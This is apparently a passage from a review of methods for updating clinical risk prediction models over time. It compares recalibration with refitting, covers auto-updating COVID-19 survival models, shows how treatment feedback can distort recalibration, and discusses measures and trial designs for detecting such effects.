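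Refitting did badly because each quarter had only about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 coefficients. One coefficient was for a large rise in creatinine, which no patient had in seven of the 24 quarters. When each update used two years of data, refitting reached a C-statistic of 0.601, about the same as recalibration.

Estimating the slope every quarter was also unreliable. By a rough calculation, a slope estimated from 456 patients, the quarterly average, has a standard error of about 0.3 for a model that ranks patients this weakly. That may be why full recalibration left the remaining slope no closer to 1 than never updating did. When each update used the latest eight quarters, the remaining slope rose to 0.92. A hospital that uses the slope to track drift therefore needs a longer window than it needs to correct the average risk.

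Recalibration can't change the order of patients within a quarter. The C-statistics in the table still differ slightly from 0.603 because they pool all the quarters, so they also compare patients whose risks had different corrections. Recalibration mainly corrected for the lower death rate, and none of the strategies made the model rank patients well.

Schnellinger and colleagues used each quarter's one-year outcomes to update the model for the next quarter, when a real hospital would not yet have known them. The comparison between strategies may still hold, but their results probably overstate the gain from frequent updates.

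A simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* shows the difference between discrimination and calibration more clearly. When the event rate rose or fell steadily, every strategy, including no updating, had a similar average C-statistic, which ended at 0.81 when the rate was falling. The fixed model's drift was visible only in the calibration intercept. When the event rate stayed constant, the updated models were slightly worse calibrated than the fixed one because they adjusted to random variation.

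### COVID-19 models that updated themselves

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) worked with Northwell Health, a group of hospitals around New York City, to develop three models of 28-day survival during the pandemic. They developed the models on 7,346 patients admitted in March and April 2020, then tested them on 25,677 patients admitted over the following two years. Survival rose from 77% among the early patients to 89% among the later ones, so the original models greatly underestimated the later patients' survival.

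The system checked the latest 2,000 patients and repeated the check every 500 patients. It updated the model if the average gap between predicted and actual risk exceeded three percentage points. It applied each correction to new patients only after the 28-day follow-up had ended, as a real hospital would have to.

For the researchers' main model, logistic recalibration cut the average gap from 11.9 points to 1.6, and changing only the intercept cut it to 2.1. The C-statistic was 0.758 without updates, 0.755 with recalibration, 0.749 with re-estimated coefficients, and 0.758 with newly chosen predictors. Neither refit improved the ranking over the model without updates, which supports the researchers' choice of the simpler recalibration method.

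The updates also made the models more useful for treatment decisions. Without them, the models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of treatment thresholds, so treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better, would have been better than following the models. With updates, the net benefit was mostly positive. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* found that a single recalibration also improved net benefit in all its cohorts. In one cohort, though, the threshold had to be about 30% or higher for the recalibrated models to do better than treating everyone.

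Levy and colleagues tracked discrimination in every window and saw only minor fluctuations, so there is no sign that their updates hid a serious decline. But only calibration triggered updates. In the example of the two converging groups, the 10-point gap would cause the system to recalibrate. The gap would then fall to zero and the system would stop responding, with the C-statistic still at 0.57. An engineer would have to notice the C-statistic or check the slope, which would be 0.30. With 2,000 patients and a model as good as Northwell's, that slope would have a standard error of less than 0.1, so it would be hard to dismiss as chance.

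A model can also rank patients very well and still fail a test of calibration. *The C-index illusion* (2026) reproduced seven published survival models, and all of them failed. One had a C-statistic of 0.96 but underestimated risk at 12, 24 and 36 months by an average of 1.8 to 2.5 points. That gap is too small to trigger an update in Levy's system, and both it and the C-statistic were measured on the data used to fit the model. The result shows that a high C-statistic can't replace a calibration check, but it doesn't show that patients would have been harmed.

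### When treatment prevents the outcome

In practice, doctors use a high stated risk as a reason to act, and their actions change the outcomes used in the next recalibration. The discussion so far has assumed that outcomes are independent of the model.

The two groups discussed earlier had risks of 10% and 40%. If doctors treat everyone in the second group and halve its risk to 20%, complications fall from 250 to 150 per 1,000 patients. The C-statistic also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, and recalibration gives a slope of 0.45. In the log, this successful treatment looks much like the decline in the earlier example.

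The next update lowers the second group's stated risk to 20%. This is correct for patients who will get the treatment, but a doctor may read it as the risk without treatment. If doctors treat only patients with a stated risk above 30%, they stop treating this group, and its actual risk returns to 40%. The following update raises the stated risk again, and doctors resume treatment.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that repeated updating can leave a model's stated risks oscillating between two values. If doctors respond less sharply, the risks may converge instead. Suppose a group's risk is 40% without treatment, and every percentage point of stated risk leads to enough treatment to lower the actual risk by half a point. Successive updates then state risks of 40%, 20%, 30% and 25%, and eventually settle at about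 27%. The stated risk then matches the patients' actual risk under treatment, but their risk without treatment is still 40%. Liley and colleagues show that such a stable point doesn't generally give the fewest bad outcomes for the available resources.

The proofs concern models that analysts refit perfectly in each round, using new patients every time. Recalibration adjusts only two numbers, but it relies on the same treated outcomes.

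Feedback can also make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients who are dying of cancer. It uses a survival model and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

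Suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived six months. Under the new policy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. If the groups are equal in size, the C-statistic rises from 0.60 to 0.71 and the recalibration slope is 2.2. Both figures suggest that the model has improved. Recalibration then lowers the fast-growing group's predicted survival to 20%, which seems to confirm that treating them would be futile.

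Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a simple case in which a hospital that treated everyone alike starts using a model with a single yes-or-no feature to decide treatment. They prove that if the same model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A gap between predicted and actual risk after deployment may therefore be evidence that the model is changing patients' outcomes. Recalibration closes that gap without showing whether the changes are for better or worse.

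### The case for automatic updating

In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue for automatic updating. They point out that the second version of EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, came 13 years after the first. By the time anyone discovers that a model has drifted, doctors may already have made wrong decisions and harmed patients. Jenkins and colleagues want to shorten the "data-action latency", the time between a change in the data and the response to it. Hospitals would feed the results of constant monitoring back into the model, and validate the whole updating system instead of each version.

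Continually updating a clinical risk model has drawbacks. A patient whose condition hasn't changed may get a different risk estimate from one day to the next, and there is no agreed way to validate a model that keeps changing. Routine hospital records also tend to have poorer data than research studies.

Levy and colleagues argue that the practical obstacles are small, since a program on a single workstation could count new patients, check calibration and update the model when necessary. They still want clinicians or developers to review the updates periodically and dashboards to report each change. Tanner (2024), who describes an updating pipeline for a cystic fibrosis model, argues that the pipeline protects performance and keeps updating principled and based on data. Logistic recalibration would have the same attraction as ACI under an approved plan for model changes, since a regulator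 could review one short rule.

More recent papers argue for putting calibration first. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) proposes treating calibration error over time as a primary unit of clinical risk and recording how long each unstable period lasts and how severe it is. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) argues that high discrimination may be out of reach when the most important factors aren't measured. One of its examples is colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver, where accurate risk estimates can still help doctors make decisions. The paper's method improved average calibration in external patient groups without materially affecting discrimination.

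Recalibration is worthwhile because a doctor who starts treatment at 35% risk needs to know whether a patient's risk is 30% or 40%, however well the model ranks patients. But calibration alone is not enough to judge the updated model, because it is the one property the update is designed to restore.

### Measures that reveal what recalibration hides

The easiest record to keep is the intercept and slope of every update, relative to the original model and with their standard errors. The spread of the corrected risks is nearly as easy to report. ACI usually compensates for a worse model by enlarging the prediction sets, while recalibration moves the stated risks towards the average, as it did when 10% and 40% became 20% and 30%. Doctors can understand that change without knowing about logits.

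An analyst should also calculate the C-statistic separately for each period, because pooling periods mixes patients whose risks were corrected differently. To check whether a change in the mix of patients explains a fall, the analyst can calculate the C-statistic expected if the original risks were right for the current patients. In the example where the high-risk group shrinks, the expected and actual figures are both 0.62, so the mix explains the whole fall. In the example where the groups' outcomes converge, the expected figure is 0.70 and the actual one is 0.57, so the relationship between predicted risks and outcomes must have changed.

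Net benefit at the threshold doctors actually use shows what the change means for decisions. In the convergence example, it would reveal the loss despite perfect calibration. But ordinary net benefit is misleading once treatment prevents outcomes, because it counts a patient saved from a complication as wrongly treated. A successful programme may therefore appear to lose value.

To detect feedback, the hospital needs to record who gets treated and compare outcomes within groups defined by the original model's risks. If the complication rate among patients with a 40% predicted risk falls to 20% while treatment becomes much more common, the treatment is a likely explanation, but it isn't if treatment rates haven't changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this kind of tracking in some cases, but warn that other changes in care can distort before-and-after comparisons.

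A comparison group gives stronger evidence. Liley and colleagues suggest leaving a random set of patients without a score, so that their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence. Those patients lose any benefit from the score, which raises an ethical problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. This tests whether using the model helps, which neither calibration nor discrimination can establish.

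Trials are slow and expensive, and the model may change before they finish. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative for programmes that treat everyone above a risk threshold and no one below it. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes mostly reflects the treatment. Updates to the model complicate this comparison because one patient's outcome can change the next patient's score. The researchers therefore calculate the scores each patient would have had under other versions of the model and threshold, and compare patients whose whole sets of scores are similar.

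In one simulation, the threshold changed every 100 patients to keep referrals to a prevention programme at 30%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. The researchers also report accurate results in simulations with recalibrated models, but have not yet tested the design on real patients. The design measures the effect only near the threshold, so it can't show whether patients at much higher or lower risk are getting the right care. The hospital also has to keep every past version of the model and threshold to calculate the missing scores.
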